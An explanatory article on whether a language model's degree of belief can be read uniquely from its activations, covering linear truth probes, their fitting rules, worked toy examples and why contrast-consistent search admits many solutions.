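# Whether a language model's credence can be read uniquely from its activations

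## What it means to read a probability from a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text by computing a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. In doing so, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to determine from these activations whether the model represents a given statement as true. They usually use a probe, a small classifier separate from the model that takes some of the activations as input and returns a value between 0 and 1. A good probe returns a value near 1 for the sentence "The city of Paris is in France."

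Researchers can build a great many probes for one model, and two of them can return different values for the same sentence. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) states that the value a probe returns can be interpreted as the model's degree of belief in the sentence. How to interpret a disagreement between probes depends on how the values are computed from the sentence.

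### From a sentence to activations

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks. If each word of the Paris sentence is one token, the sentence has eight tokens, including the full stop. The model converts each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the eight vectors through a series of processing steps called layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The activation for a given layer and token position is the vector that the layer outputs for that token.

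Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers. For the eight tokens of the Paris sentence, it computes 256 activations, or just over a million numbers. Information never flows from later tokens to earlier ones, so the activation over "Paris" is the same whether the sentence goes on to name France or Spain. Anything the model computes about the truth of the whole sentence can therefore appear only from "France" onwards.

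### From an activation to a number

Most of the probes in this literature are linear. A linear probe turns one activation h into a number p by the formula

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a single number, the bias. The score, w·h, is the sum of the numbers in h after each is multiplied by its weight. The activation can be pictured as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions and w as an arrow, the probe's direction. The score measures how far along the arrow the point lies. The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. For example, it maps 0 to 0.5, 2 to 0.88 and −2 to 0.12. Training a probe means choosing w and b so that the output is high for true statements and low for false ones.

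Suppose the activation has two numbers instead of 4,096, with h = (0.6, −1.2), w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = 0.2. The score is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. Adding the bias gives 1.7, and the sigmoid of 1.7 is about 0.85. Doubling w and b keeps w pointing in the same direction and every statement on the same side of 0.5. But the sum becomes 3.4 and the output rises to about 0.97, although the model has not changed.

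Papers vary the formula slightly. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses the form above on multiple-choice questions. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) drop the bias and subtract the average activation μ of the training statements from h, which is equivalent to setting b = −w·μ.

### The choices behind one number

A readout is the whole procedure that turns a statement into a number. Building one requires six choices, all of which apply to the Paris sentence.

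- The template is the fixed wording in which the statement reaches the model. Poulis and colleagues present the Paris sentence bare, or they put "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it.
- The layer is a free choice among the 32. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used layer 15 of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model for much of their analysis; other teams settle on other depths.
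- The token position could be "France", the full stop, or the colon after "Answer". Marks and Tegmark preferred the full stop. Over the last word, they sometimes found that activations grouped by the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.
- The training statements teach the probe what to separate. Poulis and colleagues fitted one probe on 1,116 sentences of the Paris type, half of them true. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on such sentences together with their negations, or on comparisons of numbers.
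- The probe family is the rule that picks w from the training data. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four families on the same activations: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, the difference between the average true and average false activation (a "mass-mean" probe), and a small non-linear network. Their accuracies differ, with the first two ahead.
- The scaling turns the score into the final figure. Schouten and colleagues stretch or shrink their probes until the predictions of each have the same variance on a common set of statements. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, set the average false statement to 0 and the average true statement to 1.

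The last choice is easy to overlook. After Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned a model to play a historical figure, false claims from that figure's era came out at 0.43 on their scale. This value is a position a little under halfway between two averages, not a 43% probability, though it looks like one.

With 32 layers, two token positions, the four templates from Poulis and colleagues that suit factual statements, and four probe families, there are 1,024 readouts of the Paris sentence, even with the training statements and scaling held fixed. Many of them would be poor, but the six choices do not by themselves determine which one is right.

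### Credence, and four standards for a readout

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and express it as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a person who is 80% confident that something holds and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. On a simple account, someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim should accept a price of $75 for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true. On another account, a credence is an estimate of the claim's truth value, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false.

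A language model's output probabilities concern the next token, not the strength of a belief, as *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out. For example, Marks and Tegmark found that after the words "The city of Paris is not in", their largest Llama model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, although that continuation makes the sentence false. This is why researchers are interested in probes.

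The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes degree of belief as a relation between a number, an agent at a time, and an object of belief, usually a proposition (what a sentence states, regardless of wording). That relation does not include a template, layer, token position or probe. A probe's output can therefore be the model's credence only if changing these settings does not change the output, or if there is a reason to prefer one choice of settings over the others.

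Researchers often judge a readout by four standards. Accuracy is the share of statements that the readout classifies correctly, usually with 0.5 as the cut-off between true and false. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often written AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher value than a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for chance and 0 for a perfectly reversed ranking. The values below are invented to show how accuracy and AUROC can differ.

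| Statement | Truth | Readout A | Readout B | Readout C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | true | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| The city of Dortmund is in Germany. | true | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| The city of Chicago is in Canada. | false | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The city of Hanoi is in Poland. | false | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 | | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| AUROC | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

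Readout B ranks the statements correctly but classifies them all as true. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a similar pattern in a real model. They asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from given premises. The conclusion followed in half the cases, but the model always answered yes, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet the margin by which it favoured "yes" over "no" was usually larger for the valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. Changing only the cut-off on that margin raised accuracy to 81%.

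A readout is calibrated if, for each probability p, a share p of the statements it assigns that probability are true. For example, of a hundred statements at 0.8, eighty should be true. Accuracy and AUROC do not measure calibration. A readout that gave 0.6 to every true statement and 0.4 to every false one would have perfect accuracy and AUROC but be badly calibrated, because all the statements at 0.6 would be true.

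Coherence is agreement with the rules of probability, and one can check it without knowing which statements are true. A credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation breaks the rules because the two sum to 1.05 instead of 1. Someone who bet accordingly would pay $105 for a pair of bets that together return $100. Herrmann and Levinstein also want a belief-like representation to give the same value to sentences with the same meaning, so "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should score the same with its halves swapped.

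No single standard is enough to judge a readout. If half the statements in a set are true, a readout that returns 0.5 for every statement is calibrated on that set and coherent across each statement and its negation, but it gives no information about which statements are true.

### How two readouts can differ

Two readouts can rank the same statements differently. Readouts A and C do so in the table, where C places the false claim about Chicago above the true one about Dortmund. Poulis and colleagues observed an extreme case in probes they trained on sentences of the Paris type at layers 4 to 10. These probes sorted such sentences almost perfectly, but on the negated versions ("The city of Paris is not in Australia.") their AUROC was close to 0, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence. Stretching or shifting the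 numbers doesn't change their order, so no such rescaling can reconcile two readouts that rank statements differently.

They may also agree on the order but disagree on the numbers, as A and B do, or as the toy probe did before and after its weights were doubled. Sturgeon and colleagues found this when they applied a probe trained on plain text to statements in chat format. True statements still ranked above false ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 in one model and 0.99 in another, but all the scores had shifted, so they report differences between scores instead of the scores themselves. The shift is harmless if a user only wants to know which of two statements the model treats as more likely, but it is a serious problem if the user wants a credence, because someone should accept different bets at a credence of 0.6 than at 0.9.

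Two readouts may also differ because they measure different things. "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" is false, but physicists of Darwin's time accepted it, and a text written in Darwin's voice would treat it as true. Readouts for truth, for what people of a given period believed, and for what the surrounding text assumes should therefore give this sentence different values, and all of them could be correct. Sturgeon and colleagues found directions of this sort in a single model. They trained a probe to separate falsehoods that people of a past era believed from falsehoods on the same topics that they did not. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), so moving along one barely changes the score on the other. Zhu, Zhang and Wang, in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), gave a model short stories and trained one set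 of probes for what the protagonist believes and another for what is true given the full story.

The Paris sentence cannot separate these questions because it is true, most people believe it, and almost any text would present it as true. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that this problem is general. Researchers need uncontroversial statements to train and test probes, and on such statements truth coincides with properties like "true and easily verifiable online" or "true and believed by most Westerners". A probe that detected one of those properties instead of truth would pass the same tests.

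In practice, probes can differ in several ways at once, and their probabilities alone do not show which. Schouten and colleagues gave a Llama model science claims, each after a premise that supported it. Their logistic regression probe assigned these claims 0.78 on average, and their mass-mean probe assigned 0.71. They compared each probe at its most accurate layer, after equalising the variance of the two. The gap could reflect a difference in scale, in how the probes order the claims, or in the slightly different property that each direction tracks. Finding out would require testing the probes on further statements for which the candidate properties differ.

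### One credence or several

Readouts might disagree because the model has one credence in each statement and they measure it with varying error, for example by using the wrong layer, a direction that picks up word associations, or a bad cut-off. Or the activations themselves might support several conflicting readings. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives the first explanation some support. It infers an underlying belief from many different responses to the same case, then checks how much of that belief's predictive performance remains when only the model's answer to a single request for a probability is used. The figure was over 90% for the best models and much lower for weak ones. But this is evidence about answers, and a model could answer consistently even if its activations support conflicting readings.

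The other possibility is that there is no single credence to measure. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) hypothesizes that a model's beliefs, "when they exist", arise from a bundle of internal heuristics that sometimes conflict. The paper proposes training several probes at several layers for the same claim. The model might be said to have beliefs about the matter if the probes' values nearly form one probability distribution, and otherwise it may have none. On this view, a model could have a settled credence about Paris and none about a disputed question in economics.

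If a model has one credence, readouts should converge as researchers fix their faults, and any remaining disagreement should have an identifiable cause. If it has several such states or none, well-made readouts could disagree permanently, and choosing among them would be a matter of convention.

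## How supervised probes choose different directions

Researchers fit a supervised probe to statements they have labelled true or false. Two probes can have the same model, template, layer, token position and training statements but different weight vectors w, because each probe family uses its own rule to compute w from the labelled activations.

### The fitting rules

Logistic regression is the choice of weights that makes the known labels most probable. Let y be 1 for a true training statement and 0 for a false one, and let p be the probe's output. The weights minimise

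Σ [−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + |w|² / 2C,

where the sum runs over the training statements. Each term in the sum is close to 0 when the output is near the correct label, and it grows without limit as the output nears the wrong one. The last term is a regularisation penalty, which keeps the weight vector short. A small C means a strong penalty. No formula gives the minimum in one go, so software approaches it in steps, each of which changes w by a small multiple of Σ (y − p)h − w/C. A statement that the probe already classifies with confidence has y − p near 0 and hardly affects the step. Once most statements are in that position, the hard cases near the boundary decide the direction.

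The mass-mean probe needs no steps. Its weight vector is the difference between the average true activation, μ₊, and the average false one, μ₋:

w = μ₊ − μ₋.

In a difference of means, every statement in a class counts equally, however easy it is to classify. Marks and Tegmark also give a corrected version, w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), which is the same as Fisher's linear discriminant analysis of 1936. Σ is a covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the activation varies, and which numbers vary together, among statements with the same truth value. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions in which activations vary for reasons other than truth.

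A linear support vector machine places the boundary between true and false so that the gap on either side is as wide as possible. With y = +1 for true and −1 for false, it minimises

|w|² / 2 + C Σ max(0, 1 − y(w·h + b)).

The width of the gap is 2/|w|, so a shorter weight vector gives a wider gap. The sum adds a penalty for statements that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side. Correctly classified statements on or beyond the edge of the gap add no penalty. Those on the edge help determine w, but deleting those beyond it from the training set would leave w unchanged. The trained probe outputs a score rather than a probability. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) then fit a sigmoid to the scores to get probabilities.

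Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, start from a known failure: probes trained only on affirmative sentences often break down on sentences with "not". They approximate the activation of a statement on a given topic as

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τq t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity q is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true whatever the polarity. The vector t_P does the same for affirmative statements, but with negated ones it is reversed, so the true statements lie at its tail and the false ones at its tip. Least squares fits both vectors by minimising the summed squared distance between the activations and their approximations.

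If each set contains as many true statements as false ones, the solution is simple. Let m_A be the mass-mean direction for the affirmative statements and m_N the one for the negated statements. The model implies m_A = 2(t_G + t_P) and m_N = 2(t_G − t_P), so

t_G = (m_A + m_N) / 4 and t_P = (m_A − m_N) / 4.

The general truth direction is therefore an average of two mass-mean directions. The formula also explains why probes trained on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones. Along m_A, truth moves the score of a negated statement by 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²), so such a probe ranks negated statements correctly if t_G is longer than t_P, backwards if it is shorter, and not at all if the lengths are equal. Poulis and colleagues' early-layer probes fit the backwards case, with an AUROC near 0 on negated sentences.

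The finished classifier, TTPD, uses t_G but not t_P. Bürger and colleagues first find t_G, then use logistic regression to fit a separate direction that points from negated to affirmative statements. They project every activation onto these two directions and train a small logistic regression on the two resulting numbers. They include the polarity direction because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different cut-offs.

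### One statement, two readings

Two numbers per activation are enough to make the rules disagree. Suppose that a model's activations follow

h = t(1, 0) + g(0.6, 0.8),

where t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and g is +2 or −2 for some unrelated feature, such as whether the wording is formal. True statements then sit at (2.2, 1.6) and (−0.2, −1.6), and false ones at (0.2, 1.6) and (−2.2, −1.6).

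The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the mass-mean weights are (2, 0). The true statement at (−0.2, −1.6) scores −0.4, which the sigmoid turns into 0.40. The false statement at (0.2, 1.6) gets 0.60. The probe scores the false statement higher than the true one because the unrelated feature has a component along (1, 0), and g is large enough for that component to outweigh t.

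The maximum-margin direction, (0.8, −0.6), is perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8), so g cancels out and both true statements have the same score. With weights of length 2, like those of the mass-mean probe, the true statement at (−0.2, −1.6) scores 1.6 × (−0.2) − 1.2 × (−1.6) = 1.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.83. So the same activation yields 0.40 from one standard probe and 0.83 from another.

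The covariance correction moves the mass-mean direction towards the maximum-margin one. Without added noise, the correction is undefined in this example because only g varies within a class, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. Real activations vary a little in every direction, so the table uses the covariance computed after adding independent noise of variance s² to both numbers. It also shows logistic regression fitted to the four statements at several values of C. Every weight vector is rescaled to length 2, so only the directions differ.

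| Probe | Direction | True statement at (−0.2, −1.6) | False statement at (0.2, 1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, uncorrected | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Mass-mean, corrected, s² = 4 | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Mass-mean, corrected, s² = 1 | (0.88, −0.47) | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Mass-mean, corrected, s² = 0.1 | (0.81, −0.59) | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Logistic regression, C = 0.01 | (1.00, −0.02) | 0.42 | 0.58 |
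| Logistic regression, C = 0.1 | (0.99, −0.15) | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Logistic regression, C = 1 | (0.89, −0.45) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Logistic regression, C = 10 | (0.83, −0.55) | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Maximum margin | (0.80, −0.60) | 0.83 | 0.17 |

As C grows, logistic regression moves from the mass-mean direction toward the maximum-margin one. Under a very strong penalty (small C), w stays near zero and p stays near 0.5 for every statement. The sum Σ (y − p)h then adds half of every true activation and subtracts half of every false one, which gives the mass-mean direction. With no penalty and classes that a boundary can separate perfectly, a longer w always lowers the loss, so w grows without limit. The statements closest to the boundary then dominate the sum, and the direction converges on the maximum-margin one. Marks and Tegmark consider this shift a weakness because, in their account, truth lies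 along the mass-mean direction. They also prove that if true and false activations form two Gaussian clouds with the same covariance, logistic regression with unlimited data finds the same direction as the corrected mass-mean probe.

On real activations, the rules often produce probes with similar accuracy. Bürger and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3-8B activations from all but one topic and tested them on the held-out topic. Logistic regression classified 94.6% of statements correctly, TTPD 93.9% and mass-mean 92.2%. Bao and colleagues trained four probe families on affirmative statements in eight Llama models and measured AUROC on the negated versions. The differences between families became negligible from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, and they conclude that in capable models the choice of probe matters less than the model.

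This is good evidence that the probe families mostly agree on which statements are true, but much weaker evidence that they agree on the credence. In the table, every probe except the uncorrected mass-mean and the logistic regression at C = 0.01 ranks all four statements perfectly. Yet those probes' values for the same true statement range from 0.52 to 0.83, even when their weight vectors have equal length.

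### Where the model writes and where a probe should read

In the example, turning a false statement into a true one moves its activation by (2, 0), so the model writes truth along (1, 0), but the best direction for reading it is (0.8, −0.6). *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2014) draws this distinction for brain imaging. A classifier that predicts a stimulus from many sensors can give a large weight to a sensor that carries no information about the stimulus, if that sensor helps cancel noise in the others. The second number in the example's activations is like such a sensor. It is always 0.8g and carries no information about truth, but the maximum-margin probe gives it a weight of −0.6 because it shows how much of the first number is due to g.

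Haufe and colleagues also show that multiplying a reading direction w by the covariance matrix of all the data converts it back to a writing direction. In the example, the matrix has rows (2.44, 1.92) and (1.92, 2.56), and multiplying it by (0.8, −0.6) gives (0.8, 0), which points along (1, 0). The mass-mean and maximum-margin probes therefore imply the same writing direction for truth, which removes that part of the difference between them.

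The conversion does not change either output, so the disagreement between 0.40 and 0.83 remains. But the conversion does give a reason to prefer 0.83. Subtracting g's contribution from (−0.2, −1.6) leaves (1, 0), the position of a plainly worded true statement, so the 0.40 reflects the formal wording as well as the truth.

That preference depends on new statements varying in the same way as the training statements. Suppose new statements have a different interfering feature, also ±2, along (0.6, −0.8). One of the true statements is then at (−0.2, 1.6). The maximum-margin probe gives it 0.10, while the mass-mean probe gives it 0.40. For this reason, Marks and Tegmark apply the covariance correction only to statements from the training distribution and use the plain difference of means elsewhere. A user who doesn't know which features vary in the new statements can't tell which version to trust.

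In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained probes on the attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention mechanism) of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They used 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe on the best head was 83.3% accurate on pairs it had not seen. They then trained a second probe on the same data, constraining its direction to be at right angles to the first. It still did better than chance, and they concluded that truth occupies a subspace and not just one direction.

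The toy example shows that this need not follow. Its model writes truth along a single direction. The direction at right angles to the reading direction (0.8, −0.6) is (0.6, 0.8), and along it the true statements score 2.6 and −1.4 and the false ones 1.4 and −2.6. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A reading direction tilts away from the writing direction to avoid interference, so some of the truth signal remains at right angles to it.

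Bürger and colleagues removed t_G and t_P, which are writing directions, from the training activations and trained probes on what remained. A theorem by Belrose and colleagues, which Marks and Tegmark cite, states that no linear predictor does better than a constant output once the average true and average false activations coincide. If the two directions held everything that separates true from false, the probes should therefore have failed. But a probe trained on statements about cities still separated true from false statements about cities, though it failed on other topics. The activations therefore contain topic-specific information that correlates with truth and lies outside the two general directions, and a probe trained only on cities will use it.

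### More dimensions than statements

Bürger and colleagues' six sets of affirmative statements have between 164 statements (on animals) and 1,496 (on cities), fewer than the 4,096 numbers in a Llama-3-8B activation. Let v be any vector at right angles to every training activation. Adding v to a probe's direction w changes none of the training scores, so w and w + v fit the training data equally well. With n training statements, the possible v fill a space of at least 4,096 − n dimensions, which is 3,932 for the animal statements and 2,600 for the cities. Bürger and colleagues combine topics and polarities, but they take equally many statements from each set. Since the smallest set has 164, twelve balanced sets hold at most 1,968 different statements, less than half the number of dimensions.

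If the toy example gets a third number that is 0 for all four training statements, the weights (1.6, −1.2, c) give those statements the same values whatever c is. But a new true statement at (−0.2, −1.6, 1) gets 0.83 if c is 0, 0.40 if c is −2 and 0.97 if c is 2.

In practice, the fitting rules set c to 0 by default. Mass-mean weights, and those of logistic regression or a support vector machine with a penalty, are weighted sums of the training activations, so they contain no part of v. Setting c to 0 is a sensible convention for directions the data give no evidence about, but the data don't rule out that the model uses the third number for truth.

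The covariance correction can't be applied directly here either, because a covariance matrix estimated from fewer statements than dimensions has no inverse. One common substitute adds a small constant to the matrix's diagonal, as s² does in the table. As the constant shrinks, the toy direction approaches (0.8, −0.6). Another substitute is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only in the directions where the data vary. With no noise in the toy example, it yields (0.6, 0.8), the direction of the unrelated feature, because it ignores the direction in which the classes never overlap. The true statement at (−0.2, −1.6) then gets 0.06 instead of 0.83, although both substitutes are standard.

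Perfect accuracy on the training statements also means little when dimensions outnumber statements, because a flat boundary can almost always reproduce any labelling, even a random one. Probes therefore have to be tested on new statements. Bao and colleagues replaced the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones, fitted probes on 70% of the animal statements and tested them on the rest. The AUROC was 0.50 for logistic regression and the support vector machine, and 0.58 for mass-mean. With the trained weights it was 1.0 for all three. So spare dimensions alone don't produce a truth signal that holds on new statements, but they do allow many different directions to pick up the signal when it exists.

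In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much such directions can differ. They took activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on true and false statements that they had instructed the model to judge incorrectly. They fitted logistic regression probes with no penalty and with C = 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and training accuracy stayed between 0.980 and 1.000. To see what each probe relied on, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation down into a few active features from a dictionary of 16,384. They then compared the 30 features with the largest weights in each penalised probe with the top 30 in the unpenalised one, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either.

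| Penalty setting | Jaccard index with the unpenalised probe | Shared features out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 0.62 | 23 |
| C = 0.1 | 0.43 | 18 |
| C = 0.01 | 0.07 | 4 |

Tiwari and colleagues concluded that "the features the LR probe relies on" is not well defined until someone fixes the penalty for the logistic regression (LR), and that any fixed value is arbitrary. They left LR out of their main analysis and used t_G, which has no penalty to set.

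The result covers one model and one layer, and the accuracies are for training statements, where a near-perfect score is easy to reach. It also compares lists of features, and probes with different lists could still give similar values for single statements. But the pattern matches the toy table. As the penalty grows, logistic regression moves from the maximum-margin direction towards the mass-mean one, while accuracy barely changes. Using t_G removes the arbitrary choice of penalty, but it doesn't show that t_G is the right direction, since t_G still depends on the choice of training statements.

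Such hidden differences can show up on unfamiliar material. Bürger and colleagues trained probes on simple factual statements and applied them to replies that Llama-3-8B gave in role-play scenarios, some with an incentive to lie, such as an estate agent asked about termites. On 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, TTPD was right 93.8% of the time, mass-mean 90.5% and logistic regression 79%. Across 100 training runs on random samples of the data, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.5 points for TTPD and mass-mean, but 8 points for logistic regression. Such large variation would be expected from a rule that lets a few borderline statements determine the direction.

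### Choosing and labelling the training statements

All the probe families can agree and still be wrong if two properties vary together in the training statements, because the probes all learn from the same sample. Suppose that the toy training set has only formally worded truths, at (2.2, 1.6), and informally worded falsehoods, at (−2.2, −1.6). Mass-mean, logistic regression and the support vector machine then all choose the same direction, roughly (0.81, 0.59). A probe in that direction with weights of length 2 gives the informally worded truth at (−0.2, −1.6) a value of 0.10.

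In Marks and Tegmark's statements about the locations of cities, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability Llama-2-70B assigns to the text. For the negated versions, the correlation is −0.63. A probe trained only on the affirmative statements can do well by using probability or a related property, such as how closely a city and a country are associated. Adding the negated statements to the training data penalises that solution, because the correlation reverses. Training on both improved accuracy on other negated statements. Similarly, adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements improved accuracy on other topics, and in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models these probes classified more than 95% of Spanish–English translations correctly.

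A probe's direction also depends on how its training statements are labelled, and some statements have no obviously right label. "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" is neither true nor false in the usual sense, since neither place exists. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the labelling of such statements affects a probe, using sixteen open models and statements about cities, medical treatments and word definitions. Besides true and false statements, the data included synthetic statements about invented names, fictional statements about places like Bikini Bottom, and random noise. The researchers trained a maximum-margin probe on the activations of all the tokens in each statement, first to separate true statements from everything else, and then again with one of the extra groups relabelled as true.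 The activations and the labels of the true and false statements stayed the same.

| Domain | Predictions that changed when synthetic statements counted as true |
|---|---|
| City locations | 4.8% |
| Medical treatments | 12.2% |
| Word definitions | 40.6% |

For word definitions, 32.7% of all predictions switched from true to not true, which accounted for most of the changes. The retrained direction in this domain was often nearly perpendicular to the original. Relabelling fictional statements changed far fewer predictions, about 1% for cities and medical treatments and fewer than 10% for word definitions.

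Dies and colleagues attribute the gap to familiarity. Synthetic statements look like facts but concern names the models have never met, and their activations lie close to those of real true and false statements. Fictional statements form a separate cluster farther away, so a boundary can accommodate them without rotating much. Their distance measurements support this. For word definitions, synthetic statements were on average 0.33 from the true ones, while fictional statements were 1.41 away. True and false definitions were only 0.14 apart, so the boundary between them can shift easily.

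The make-up of the training sets may also explain part of the result. The word-definition data contains 3,500 synthetic statements and 2,469 true ones, so after relabelling, most of the "true" class consists of statements about invented words. This can't fully explain the result, because synthetic statements make up the smallest share of the relabelled class in the medical data, yet predictions changed more often there than in the city data.

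Dies and colleagues attribute the shifts to weaknesses in how the models represent truth, not to the probe. This is hard to accept in full, because the results changed when they repeated the experiment with a mean-difference probe. Fictional statements then caused the most changes in all three domains, and word definitions went from the least stable domain to the most stable. Dies and colleagues attribute this to the mean-difference probe's sensitivity to where the centre of each group lies. They may be right, but the experiment gives no independent way to decide which probe reflects the model.

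## Why contrast-consistent search has many solutions

A supervised probe depends on labels from people, who sometimes disagree or don't know the right label. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which fits a probe without labels. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. Doing without labels removes one source of disagreement between probes, but a very large number of probes meet CCS's condition.

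### The method

CCS starts with a set of yes-or-no questions and turns each into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Is Paris in France? Yes" and "Is Paris in France? No". One text is true and the other false, but CCS doesn't use labels showing which is true. The model processes both texts, and CCS takes the activation at the last token of each.

The two activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and also because one text is true and the other false. Only the second difference is of interest, so CCS tries to remove the first by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. This normalisation gives both groups the same mean. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, though they consider this step less important.

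A linear probe then assigns a number to each text. Let p₊ be the number for the text ending in "Yes" and p₋ the number for the text ending in "No". Training chooses the probe's weights and bias to minimise the average over all pairs of

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two numbers sum to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. A probe could also meet this condition by giving 0.5 to every text, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises pairs in which neither number is close to 0. A pair with values 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and a pair with 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Neither term uses truth labels.

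The final reading for a question is the average of the two estimates that the answer is yes, (p₊ + 1 − p₋) / 2. For the pair with p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.2, the reading is 0.85. CCS answers "yes" when the reading is above 0.5.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. Excluding one model whose training had included most of the datasets, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, and 83.7% for a supervised logistic regression on the same activations. They argued that CCS works because truth has consistency properties that few other features of a language model are likely to share.

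### True and false can trade places

Reversing the sign of every weight and of the bias turns each output p into 1 − p. The values 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the reading for the question drops from 0.85 to 0.15. The consistency loss stays at 0.01, because the sum of the two outputs still differs from 1 by 0.1.

The confidence loss does change, from 0.04 to 0.01, but only because it measures how close the smaller probability is to 0 and not how close the larger one is to 1. This gives CCS a slight preference for low outputs, which has nothing to do with truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) corrects this by using min(p₊, p₋, 1 − p₊, 1 − p₋)². Both versions of the probe then have a total loss of 0.02, so the loss gives no reason to prefer a credence of 0.85 to one of 0.15.

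CCS can sort questions into two groups, but it can't tell which group has "yes" as its answer. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set, which requires labels. They also describe a way to choose without labels. If CCS puts statements A and B in different groups, one of them must be false, so "A and B" is also false, and the group containing it is the false one. They say this is possible in principle if the model can evaluate such combinations.

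### Any yes-or-no feature can reach zero loss

The swap alone would be a minor problem, but Farquhar and colleagues proved that truth and its reverse are not the only solutions. Let h be any feature that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, and consider a probe with p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. The two numbers always sum to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. The reading for each question is then h, and the proof doesn't depend on what h means.

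For the questions "Is Paris in France?" and "Is Dortmund in Germany?", one probe could track the right answer and another could track whether the city is a national capital.

| Probe | Paris, "Yes" | Paris, "No" | Dortmund, "Yes" | Dortmund, "No" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right answer, reversed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| City is a capital | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
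| City is not a capital | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The capital probe assigns 0 to the claim that Dortmund is in Germany, and its loss is as low as the truth probe's. With n questions, 2ⁿ assignments have a loss this low, and only one of them matches the truth on every question. For 600 questions, 2ⁿ has 181 digits.

The example also shows why the questions need a mix of right answers. Both answers here are "yes", so the first row is the same as a probe for the word "Yes", which normalisation removes. Burns and colleagues avoided this by balancing the two answers in every dataset. But exact balancing requires knowing the answers, so even this unsupervised method relies slightly on labels.

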